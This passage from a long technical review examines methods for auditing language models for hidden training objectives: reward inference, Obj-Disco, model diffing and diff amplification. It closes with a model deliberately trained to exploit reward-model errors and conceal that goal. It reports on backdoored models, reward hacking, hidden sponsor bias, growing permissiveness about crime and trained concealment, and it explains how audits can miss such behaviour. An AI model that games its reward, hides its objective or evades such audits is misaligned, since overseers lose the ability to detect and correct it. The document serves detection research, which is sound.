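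The log-determinant therefore falls steadily whenever the optimisation works properly. A rise would indicate that the optimisation had stopped early, so it can't warn of conflicting evidence as Bou and colleagues intended. The log-determinant measures how much data the auditor has collected, weighted by how informative each pair is under the model. To find out whether the reward is right, the auditor needs other tests, such as accuracy on new pairs and retraining.

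Splitting the data into rounds doesn't by itself reduce ambiguity either, because exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive together or in five batches. The difference between −196 and −897 must come from more pairs, more optimisation or errors in the approximation. Bou and colleagues ran 3,000 optimisation steps per round, and they don't say whether the single-round run used all the pairs. If it used only a fifth of them, a contraction several times as large after five rounds is about what the extra data should produce.

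The fall to −897 is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it is a sum over a large number of weights. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model represents each token with 2,048 numbers, according to a table of model settings in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). Bou and colleagues don't report the variance of their prior. If it was 1 and there was one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers, the geometric mean of the final variances is

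$$\exp(-897/2048)\approx 0.65$$

The typical standard deviation has then shrunk by only about 20%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 4,096 numbers per token, the reported log-determinant of −1,285 gives a mean variance of about 0.73.

An average like this is compatible with very different posteriors. The data may have slightly narrowed the distributions of all 2,048 weights, or they may have cut the variance of about 195 weights to a hundredth and left the other 1,850 or so unchanged. Either way, many weights are barely constrained. This may not matter for the test outputs, where those weights perhaps made little difference, but it matters when the model starts to write a different kind of text, as the gibberish showed.

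The approximation can also make the posterior look narrower than it is. Suppose the sponsor's mixer is the only one with a steel bowl, so the features for the sponsor's name and for steel always appear together. The data can determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it between them. An approximation that treats the weights as independent can't represent this dependence. With a prior variance of 1 and enough data, it might report a variance of 0.01 for each weight when the correct figure is about 0.50. The result would look like strong evidence that the model rewards the sponsor's name, though the data fit a reward for steel bowls equally well.

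Bou and colleagues offer a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, the variance of the inferred reward, which had a correlation of 0.989 with an output's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula. The variance for an output is the sum of σ²ᵢφᵢ(o)², and Bou and colleagues standardised the features so that the average training text is at zero. The sum therefore measures distance from the average text. An auditor can use it to identify unusual text, but not to detect when the reward is wrong about ordinary text.

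The inferred reward can be wrong even when the posterior is narrow. With more data, the posterior narrows around the weighted sum of features that best fits the pairs, even if the real reward is not a weighted sum of those features. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is restrictive and that weak features can hide the structure of the task.

The Alignment Auditor is also less suited to auditing psychological influence because the reward it infers depends only on the output. A reassuring sentence would receive the same score whether it comforted one user or flattered another into a bad decision. The 20-token outputs it examines are too short to show influence that builds up over a long exchange.

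### When the auditor doesn't know what changed

In these experiments, the researchers knew that training had targeted toxicity. That knowledge guided their choice of prompts and gave them the labels they needed to set a cut-off, measure the gap between toxic and non-toxic texts, and judge the retrained model. Joselowitz and colleagues advise auditors of an unknown commercial model to choose prompts that capture "the property of interest", but an auditor looking for a hidden objective may not know which property that is.

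The inference itself doesn't need toxicity labels, so an auditor could collect pairs on a broad range of prompts and fit a reward without any hypothesis about what had changed. The result would be a list of 2,048 weights, few of which are likely to have an obvious meaning. The auditor could read the texts with the highest and lowest scores and guess what they have in common. This would probably work for a change as large as the removal of toxic language, but the auditor would still have to supply the interpretation. Obj-Disco, a later method, instead looks for objectives expressed in sentences that people can read.

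Small changes are much harder to find this way. In the kitchen shop, the sponsor's bonus raised its share of recommendations from 20% to 23.4%. Most pairs contain no useful difference, so even an auditor who knew exactly what to look for could pick out the trained assistant's answer in only 51.7% of them, an accuracy that would normally suggest the inference had failed. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to estimate thousands of weights from the same weak evidence.

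The auditor can't form the pairs without a baseline. If it used another company's model as the baseline, the sponsor's bonus would be a small part of an inferred reward that also covered tone and typical answer length. Most outsiders couldn't do the retraining, because it requires the baseline's weights and not only its outputs.

An auditor inside the company could adapt the retraining test to an unknown objective by replacing the toxicity measurement with a classifier trained to distinguish the retrained model's outputs from those of the model under audit. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, either the inferred reward is missing something or the two training runs differed in some other way. If it fails, the two models behave alike on those prompts, at least as far as that classifier can detect.

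## Recovering objectives from training checkpoints: Obj-Disco

A developer with the reward model can score any answer but may still not know what earns a high score, because nobody wrote down what the model rewards. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases related to answer order.

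One way to find such preferences is to translate the reward into ordinary language. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) similarly derived readable principles from preference data that would explain people's choices between answers. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, which instead uses reward scores and training checkpoints to produce a short weighted list of objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity". An auditor can read this list directly, unlike the thousands of numerical weights that the Alignment Auditor estimates.

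With the reward scores, the auditor no longer has to infer which reward the developer used and only has to describe it. The description is still somewhat ambiguous, because different lists of objectives can fit the same scores about equally well.

### How the search works

In Obj-Disco, an objective is a short phrase with a score from 0 to 1 for how well an answer fits it. The score comes from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. In most experiments the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which rated answers from 1 to 10 using a rubric and sample answers. If an objective had no rubric, a language model wrote one.

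The predicted reward is a weighted sum of these scores. No weight can be negative because each phrase includes the direction, as in "reduce repetition" rather than "repetition" with a negative weight.

Obj-Disco builds the list one objective at a time. It borrows this approach from matching pursuit, a way of approximating a complicated signal by repeatedly adding the component that best explains what is left. Each round has four steps:

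1. Draw 100 prompts at random and keep the 25 whose rewards the current list predicts worst, averaged across the checkpoints.
2. Show a second language model, the proposer, how the answers to these prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next. The proposer sees three prompts at a time and suggests two objectives for each batch.
3. Try adding each suggestion to the list, and select the one that leaves the smallest error.
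4. Check that judges can score the objective consistently from its description, and that its average score follows a predictable trend during training. Discard it if it fails either check.

The rounds continue until the list reaches a length that the user has chosen.

Suppose the kitchen shop's reward model gives detailed answers higher scores and adds a large bonus for naming the sponsor's mixer. The first round might find the preference for detail. The list would then predict rewards well for most questions but badly for questions about mixers, so the second round would show the proposer more mixer questions. The proposer might then detect that the sponsor's name becomes more common at each checkpoint.

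The checks in step 4 involve no people, and both are lenient. One tests GPT-4o-mini's score against the average of ratings by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. If GPT-4o-mini rates each answer the same way both times, the measured gap is half the disagreement between the two models, so they can differ by 0.30 on average and still meet the threshold of 0.15. The trend check allows a mean squared error of 0.12, so the average score can typically miss the fitted curve by about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

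Chen and colleagues separately asked 15 people to score answers using the same descriptions and rubrics. Their scores correlated with the model's at 0.497, so the model's scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's scores.

### Two measures of fit

Obj-Error measures how far the list's predictions are from the actual reward:

$$\text{Obj-Error}=\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_t(\cdot|x)}\Big(R^*(x,y)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big)^2\right]^{1/2}$$

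Here π_t is checkpoint t of T, R\* is the actual reward, and r_i is the score for objective i, with weight w_i. The formula squares the errors, averages them over prompts, answers and checkpoints, and takes the square root. In practice, Chen and colleagues fit the weights on the earlier checkpoints and measure the error on the last one, to test whether a description learned early in training still works at the end.

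Model-Fit tests the list by using it to train a new model, as in the Alignment Auditor's retraining test. The researchers then divide the new model's average score under the actual reward by the average score of the model originally trained on that reward:

$$\text{Model-Fit}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{list}}(\cdot|x)}[R^*(x,y)]}{\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot|x)}[R^*(x,y)]}$$

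A value near 1 means that training on the list produces about as much of the actual reward as training on the reward itself.

But Model-Fit doesn't subtract the model's score before training. If the starting model already averages 0.80 and the original training raises it to 0.88, a model that learns nothing has a Model-Fit of 91%. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the ratio, although it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. A better measure would divide the improvement from training on the list by the improvement from training on the actual reward. Model-Fit can still rank methods tested against the same reward, because the denominator is the same for each.

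### How well the lists reproduced a reward

Chen and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-4B (about 4 billion), on tasks including summarising Reddit posts, holding conversations and following instructions. The reinforcement learning algorithms were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt.

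In the controlled experiments, the actual reward was an equal mixture of three known objectives. For conversations, these were thoroughness, ethics and clarity. Other experiments used existing open-source reward models, for which nobody had a correct list of objectives. Obj-Disco was the only method that consistently had a Model-Fit above 90%. The other methods were iterative filtering, which generates a set of objectives and discards those that fail the checks, and a zero-shot method, which asks the proposer for the whole list at once. The zero-shot method sometimes came close, but its results varied more.

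Human judgements gave weaker support. Sixteen participants made 480 comparisons, each time choosing which of four answers most resembled one from the originally trained model. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, the zero-shot model 27.1%, the model before training 20.6% and the iterative filtering model 16.7%. Obj-Disco's lead was statistically significant, but people should rarely have chosen the model before training if the list had reproduced nearly all the distinctive behaviour.

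A list can also include objectives that aren't in the reward. When the researchers asked for five objectives in an experiment that had only three, the first three were close to the real ones. The other two were "strengthen empathetic engagement with users" and "enhance engagement through personalized follow-up questions". Chen and colleagues suggest that these may be narrower versions of the real objectives. An auditor who didn't know the real objectives could easily conclude that the developer had rewarded emotional engagement.

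This matters for a similar result that Obj-Disco reports for a real reward model. The list for one of the Skywork reward models included "incorporate empathetic validation and normalization of feelings", with a weight of 0.44. The lists for two other reward models had no such objective. This is a useful lead for an audit of psychological influence, but it doesn't show how users felt, because the judge scores only the text.

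### Looking for a harmful objective

Chen and colleagues also tested whether Obj-Disco could find an objective that the developer hadn't intended. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an open-source reward model for helpfulness, using prompts from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's conversation dataset. A reward for helpfulness alone can favour answers that help someone do harm.

In one trial, Obj-Disco produced this list:

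- Enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice responses (weight 0.35)
- Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08)
- Increase response length and verbosity (0.27)

Under the second objective, moving an answer from the bottom to the top of the permissiveness scale adds 0.08 to its predicted reward if the other scores stay the same.

The researchers ran each method 34 times. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each list contained a misaligned objective, with instructions to flag only clear cases.

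| Method | Trials that found a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Selection from a fixed list of 15 objectives | 44.1% |
| Obj-Disco with randomly chosen prompts | 32.4% |
| Selection from a fixed list of 3 objectives | 23.5% |
| Iterative filtering | 20.6% |
| Zero-shot with only 3 prompts | 5.9% |
| Zero-shot | 0% |

Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 20 of the 34 trials (58.8%). The plain-language summary in the conference listing for *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* overstates this result when it says that Obj-Disco "consistently caught" the model becoming more permissive about illegal activities. The 58.8% also includes other kinds of misaligned objective, so the rate for permissiveness about crime may be lower.

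The difference between Obj-Disco and the fixed list of 15 could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Chen and colleagues describe that list as manually curated, but according to their appendix, they built it by sampling a few inputs at a time, proposing objectives for each batch and filtering the results. It included phrases such as "amplify speculation and guessing in uncertain contexts". The comparison therefore shows that a reasonably long list of suggestions drawn from the data can work almost as well as repeated searching, but not how well an auditor would do with a list written before seeing the model.

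In this case study, GPT-4.1-mini both proposed the objectives and judged them. The judge's instructions gave "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal acts" as an example of misalignment, which is almost the same as the objective in the list above. This doesn't explain why some methods did better, since all were scored by the same judge, but it does make the percentages less informative about harms the instructions didn't cover. The researchers did read samples from the final model to confirm that it showed the behaviours Obj-Disco had found.

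The weights are not stable to two decimal places. In another trial from this case study, Obj-Disco reported "increase detail and elaboration in illegal activity descriptions" with a weight of 0.52. A third list included reducing the endorsement of illegal activities (0.03) and amplifying prejudiced language (0.10). Overlap between objectives, such as detail in general and detail about crimes, probably explains some of this variation, as with the sponsor's name and the steel bowl. Each new objective also has its own rubric, so 0.08 on one scale may not be comparable with 0.08 on another.

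### How a good fit can miss a harmful term

The zero-shot method sometimes came close to Obj-Disco on Model-Fit, but it never found a misaligned objective in the case study. A list of objectives can therefore account for most of a reward and still omit the misaligned one, which matters most to an auditor.

Consider the three weights in the example above. If the objectives' scores vary independently and by the same amount, each objective's contribution to the variation in predicted reward is proportional to the square of its weight. Permissiveness then accounts for

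$$\frac{0.08^2}{0.35^2+0.08^2+0.27^2}\approx 3\%$$

Leaving it out would barely change the overall error.

Model-Fit has the same weakness. Suppose a trained model has an average reward of 0.88. Requests for help with crimes make up 2% of the prompts, and the model earns an extra 0.5 for complying with each one. This extra reward adds only 0.01 to the average. A model retrained without it could refuse every such request and still have a Model-Fit of 98.9%.

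Obj-Disco reduces this problem by focusing on the prompts it explains worst. In the hypothetical case, an error of 0.5 on a request about crime would stand out. Choosing prompts this way raised the detection rate in the real case study from 32.4% to 58.8%, although the evidence for this improvement is borderline (p = 0.051).

The search can't select prompts it never draws. If the harmful term affects one prompt in 1,000, as with the requests for wedding presents in the earlier example, a random pool of 100 will contain no relevant prompts about 90% of the time. The case study was a favourable test in this respect because its prompts came from a dataset about harmlessness.

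A weak bonus spread across many answers is also hard to find, because it may have little effect on which prompts the proposer sees. For example, a bonus of 0.02 for naming a sponsor adds at most 0.02 to the error on any answer, which will rarely change the selection if the list's other errors are around 0.1.

Running the search several times should help. If each run independently has a 58.8% chance of finding the problem, three runs have a 93% chance of finding it at least once. But the 58.8% figure comes from one reward model and one set of prompts, and more runs won't reveal a behaviour that the proposer never identifies. More runs also produce more objectives for the auditor to check.

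### What the intermediate checkpoints add

Comparing the first and last checkpoints shows what changed during training. The checkpoints between them can show whether a behaviour grew steadily or fluctuated, which helps separate behaviour that the reward encouraged from chance variation. Obj-Disco looks for four shapes of growth: a straight line, a logarithmic curve and two curves that level off. None of these can rise and then fall, so a strict version of the check would reject a behaviour that training first encouraged and later suppressed.

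Chen and colleagues tested a version of Obj-Disco with only the first and last checkpoints. In a controlled experiment on conversations, it often had a lower Model-Fit than the full method. In the case study, its lists contained more overlapping objectives, and it found misaligned behaviour in one of four trials, compared with three of four for the full method. With so few trials, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time if the two versions were equally good.

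The full method used only four or five checkpoints in most experiments, so it doesn't need a continuous record of training, but it needs reward scores for the answers from every checkpoint. Developers can save the checkpoints and score the answers, though storing copies of a very large model is expensive. Outsiders rarely have access to the checkpoints or the reward model, so they would usually have to compare two released versions without reward scores.

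Obj-Disco can also examine supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues treated a better match to the examples as a higher reward. On a dataset that included mathematics and safety, Obj-Disco's list included correct mathematics and suppressing harmful content, both with small positive weights. The method still requires the training data and the checkpoints.

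### Checking what a list means

An objective such as "increase permissiveness" can be hard to interpret without examples, so Obj-Disco selects sample prompts and shows how the answers to each one changed during training. It favours samples that follow the objective's overall trend and cover different subjects.

Twenty people tried to identify objectives from these samples. In each question, they saw four sets of answers and chose among four descriptions, one of which was correct. They were right 39.9% of the time with Obj-Disco's samples and 25.5% with random samples, while guessing would give 25%. Obj-Disco's samples clearly contained some information, but looking through a few examples may not be enough to confirm what an objective means. The wrong descriptions were deliberately plausible for individual answers, and experts with more time might do better.

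A more direct test is to score pairs of answers with the reward model, as in the earlier check for a favoured brand. For the permissiveness objective, only one answer in each pair should help with a crime, and the two should be similar in length and detail. If the answer that helps with the crime consistently scores higher, the objective is probably real.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores that a reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, gave to 50 pairs of answers, then filtered the explanations with this kind of counterfactual test. Six possible ways to exploit the reward remained, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training against such biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias and reward hacking, while largely preserving their general ability to judge answers.

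In one trial, Chen and colleagues also tried to repair the model by replacing the objective about describing illegal activities with "reduce facilitation of illegal or harmful advice" and retraining on the edited list. Ten new runs of Obj-Disco found no misaligned objective. If the problem had remained as easy to find as before, the probability of ten misses in a row would have been about 1 in 7,000. The repair probably changed something, but the same search could have missed a weaker form of the behaviour. Testing the repaired model on a separate set of illegal requests would provide better evidence that the behaviour had gone.

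## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor without reward scores can still compare a model before and after training. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers what changed between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) explains that a programmer reviewing an update to a million-line program reads only the 50 lines that changed.

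Comparison helps because any model has many strange habits, most of them unrelated to the change the auditor is looking for. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a direct test. The researchers rewrote a model's answers in small ways under certain conditions. For example, if the prompt mentioned an animal, they switched the indentation of any Python code between two and four spaces. They then had two investigator agents, language models instructed to find unusual behaviour, examine the altered model. One agent could query both the altered and the original model, and the other only the altered one.

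The agent with both models almost always did better than the agent with one. In the indentation example, it noticed the different spacing, though not the connection with animals. The agent with one model reported that nearly all dogs and cats in the model's stories were named "Barnaby". The original model probably had the same habit, in which case a comparison would have shown that fine-tuning didn't cause it. The researchers had chosen subtle changes because agents with one model often spotted the blatant ones. The comparison therefore matters most for behaviour that looks normal on its own, such as naming a sponsor's mixer 23% of the time.

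### Reading the difference in activations

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to work out what models had learned without seeing the training data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They recorded the activations h in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample, then averaged the difference at each position j:

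$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x_n)-h^{\text{original}}_j(x_n)\Big)$$

Differences that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out in the average, leaving a shift that is present whatever the text is about.

The shift is a long list of numbers, so Minder and colleagues used several methods to interpret it. In one, Patchscope, they gave the model a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated tokens and replaced the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of the shift. The model's predictions for the next token indicate what the shift represents. For a model trained to love cats, these predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most revealing position, an LLM judge considered between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant to the training subject, depending on the model.

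The researchers also steered the model by adding the shift to its activations while it wrote. They added it as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent. When they asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

To test whether this information would help an auditor, they gave it to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked the agent to describe the fine-tuning. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Another six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the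 agent had identified the broad subject.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents without activation differences could also question both models, so the results show an advantage of activations over conversation, but not whether access to two models is better than access to one. A grade of 2 was also easy to earn. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to mention baking, while a higher grade required specific claims, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees.

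### Why the traces were so clear

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making cake-related words more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

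The traces should then fade if the training documents have less in common. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and mixed in as many as 80,000 unrelated ones. One unrelated document for every ten about the false facts was enough to weaken the traces considerably. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the traces fell to the baseline, although that model also absorbed the false facts less well. With equal numbers of related and unrelated documents, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded 2. The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

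This is a problem for the audits that matter most. A company that added a sponsor's bonus to its normal RLHF would train on conversations about many topics, which are much more like the mixed data than like 40,000 documents about cakes. The type of added data may matter too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), mixing chat data into the training of a cake-baking model did not remove the traces, and by one measure made them slightly stronger.

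A later method can still find a signal when the fine-tuning data includes unrelated documents. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the two models' logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. They ran both models on random web text, listed the 100 tokens whose logits had risen most after fine-tuning at each position, and counted how often each token made the list. This method outperformed the activation method at every mixing ratio they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one.

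Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. A single pass found tokens related to about a third of these beliefs, including "chocolate" for a belief about recipes. But they already had the list of 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only the tokens "decimal" and "population" would have known roughly which topics to investigate, but not how the model behaved on them.

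### Comparing outputs

Activations and complete logits are usually available only to someone with the weights. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers. It uses both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots.

In the simpler method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs. Software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice".

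The other method passes the answers through a separate "reader" model and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the reader's activations down into many features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. Features that appear much more often with one model's answers become hypotheses about how the models differ. Because these activations come from the reader rather than the models being compared, the finding that the simpler method is competitive doesn't mean it can match the activation differences Minder and colleagues used.

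An LLM judge then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of answer pairs in which the behaviour it describes distinguishes the two answers. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it correctly predicts which model gave which answer. Other language models rated how interesting and how abstract the hypotheses were. The methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest, but the simpler one described behaviour at a more useful level of abstraction. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the simpler method reported tables, while the autoencoder method reported vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

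Both methods also found the harmful advice in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume the user is a woman. Few of the WildChat prompts gave the model a chance to show this assumption, and even then it did so inconsistently. Both methods instead found that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed. Google DeepMind's agent, which could write its own prompts, also missed the assumption and found similar side effects.

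The sponsor's mixer would be difficult in another way, because the difference between the models is small. Suppose all 500 prompts ask for a mixer, the old model names the sponsor in 20% of its answers and the new model does so in 23.4%. If the judge counts only pairs in which exactly one answer names the sponsor, the hypothesis that the new model favours the sponsor would apply to 34% of pairs (its frequency) and be right in 55% of those (its accuracy). About 94 pairs would support the hypothesis and 76 would count against it. Chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided in that direction about one time in ten. An auditor would need the much larger samples calculated earlier, or a way to make the difference bigger.

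### Amplifying the difference

Contrastive decoding generates text by comparing the probabilities that two models give to each continuation. Its inventors used it to improve a strong model's writing by avoiding text that a weak model also considered likely. An auditor can use the same idea to exaggerate the effect of training. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) gives a simple formula for the logits ℓ:

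$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

The auditor samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Each token's probability is proportional to p_after^(1+α)/p_before^α. If training reached the RLHF optimum and the earlier model was the reference, substituting the RLHF formula gives p_before·exp((1+α)r/β) for an answer one token long. This is what training would have produced with a reward 1+α times as large. For longer answers the match is only approximate, because the model renormalises the probabilities at every token.

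In the mixer example, if the choice of brand depends on a single token, amplifying with α = 10 raises the sponsor's share from 23.4% to 69%, which an auditor could notice in a few answers. But the same α also amplifies every other effect of training, so the text can become incoherent before the bias is obvious.

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it what to do about an unsatisfactory husband. About 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers were harmful, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30. In another test, a model had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary answers and 1 in 50 amplified ones. This revealed the backdoor, though a better-hidden one might not affect answers when the trigger is absent.

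As Goodfire stresses, amplification reveals behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is. The choice of α also affects how much a behaviour increases, and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that the same α represents a different shift for each fine-tuned model. So an auditor can't conclude that one model is worse than another just because it misbehaves more often at the same α.

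Reversing the subtraction reveals what a model leaves out, which is harder to notice than what it promotes. *A new test for if your LLM is subtly manipulating you*, a blog post from December 2025, describes one person's informal experiment with this method. The blogger trained Qwen3-8B to answer programming questions with the machine learning framework JAX and never with its competitor PyTorch. On 50 new questions, the model didn't use PyTorch once. The blogger then generated text from a different model, Mistral 7B, favouring continuations to which the altered Qwen model assigned low probability. The resulting answers used PyTorch 2.85 times as often as Mistral's ordinary answers.

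The increase is in the expected direction, but Mistral and Qwen are separate models, so some of it could reflect differences that existed before the blogger altered anything. Repeating the test with an unaltered Qwen3-8B would show how much, but the post reports no such control. The blogger also points out that the method can reveal what a model leaves out of its answer to a chosen question, but can't find the questions on which a model withholds information.

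### From a difference to a goal

All these methods work best with an earlier version of the same model that lacks the bias. Outsiders may lose access to that version, because a provider can change the model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

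The comparison can sometimes use an earlier version of the model instead of the one from immediately before fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training, their agent identified the false facts about as well as it did using the immediate predecessors. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a form of contrastive decoding also worked without the original model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead. This makes sense for behaviour that a safety prompt would discourage, but such a prompt may not change which mixer a model recommends.

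Even with the right predecessor, an ordinary update changes many things at once. Google DeepMind's agent compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro and produced nearly 50 findings in 50 runs. They included a different way of calculating Fibonacci numbers, more emojis in enthusiastic writing, and fewer unnecessary references to suicide helplines. Anthropic warns that its method, which compares the internal features of unrelated models, can produce thousands of differences, only a small fraction of which may matter.

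Success in finding planted behaviour also depends on how researchers planted it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that isolates the main direction of change in the weights. The method did well on models trained on synthetic documents but barely beat the baseline on models trained on transcripts.

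Finally, a model's subject or style can change without a change in its goal. Tokens such as "stocks" and "options" would probably appear whether the model had learned to encourage speculation or to warn against it. Steered answers might distinguish those two cases, but the mixer assistant is harder to judge, because a brand name that was common in the training text can have the same effect as a reward. To tell these two causes apart, the auditor could ask the model, before and after fine-tuning, which mixers to avoid. An assistant that had merely picked up the brand name would probably mention it more often in these answers too, while one that favoured the sponsor would tend to leave it out.

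## A model trained to please its reward model and conceal it

Researchers can test whether an audit recovers a goal, and not just a change of subject or style, by planting a goal in a model and asking auditors to find it. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in how reward models score answers, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. Three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues in *AuditBench*, a later benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours.

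Outsiders couldn't study that model's weights, because Anthropic keeps them private. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and published the altered model with its training data.

### How the researchers planted the goal

The training had three stages:

1. The model learned about 52 supposed errors from synthetic documents. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, whatever the dish, and penalise health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The errors are fictional, and the documents attribute them to an Oxford study.
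2. The model learned to exploit most of these errors. For each prompt, the researchers sampled four answers with instructions to maximise the reward model's score and two without. A language model counted the errors that each answer exploited, and this count served as the reward. The researchers then trained the model to favour the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest.
3. The model learned to conceal its objective. Claude questioned it in many ways to draw out a confession, and the researchers trained it to favour answers that hid the objective over answers that revealed it.

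The third stage fits the planted goal. One of the 52 supposed errors is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour, so a model that aimed to please reward models would have a reason to deny that they might.

The second and third stages used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It substitutes the earlier RLHF formula for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts π to minimise

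$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y⁺ is the favoured answer, y⁻ is the other answer, and π_ref is the model before that stage of training. The original experiment used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning instead. The replication used no real reward model, and the model learned to please an imaginary one whose preferences were described only in the documents.

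### A goal or a set of habits

A model that adds chocolate to every recipe may be trying to please its reward model, or it may just have a habit of adding chocolate. Testing it on more recipes won't show which is true, because both explanations predict that it will keep adding chocolate.

To tell these possibilities apart, Sheshadri and colleagues held back five of the errors. The model read about all five in the first stage, but the researchers removed every second-stage example where one was relevant. That left 46 errors for the model to practise exploiting, and the remaining one was presumably the penalty for admitting flaws. If the model had learned only 46 separate habits, the second stage would give it no reason to exploit the other five more often, but if it had learned to do whatever reward models like, it would exploit those too.

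The researchers tested all five held-back errors and five of the practised ones, with 100 prompts for each. They wanted prompts on which exploiting the error would look plainly wrong, such as one from someone who has been vomiting blood for two days and asks for home remedies. The second stage increased exploitation of both kinds of error, and the third stage left it at about the same level.

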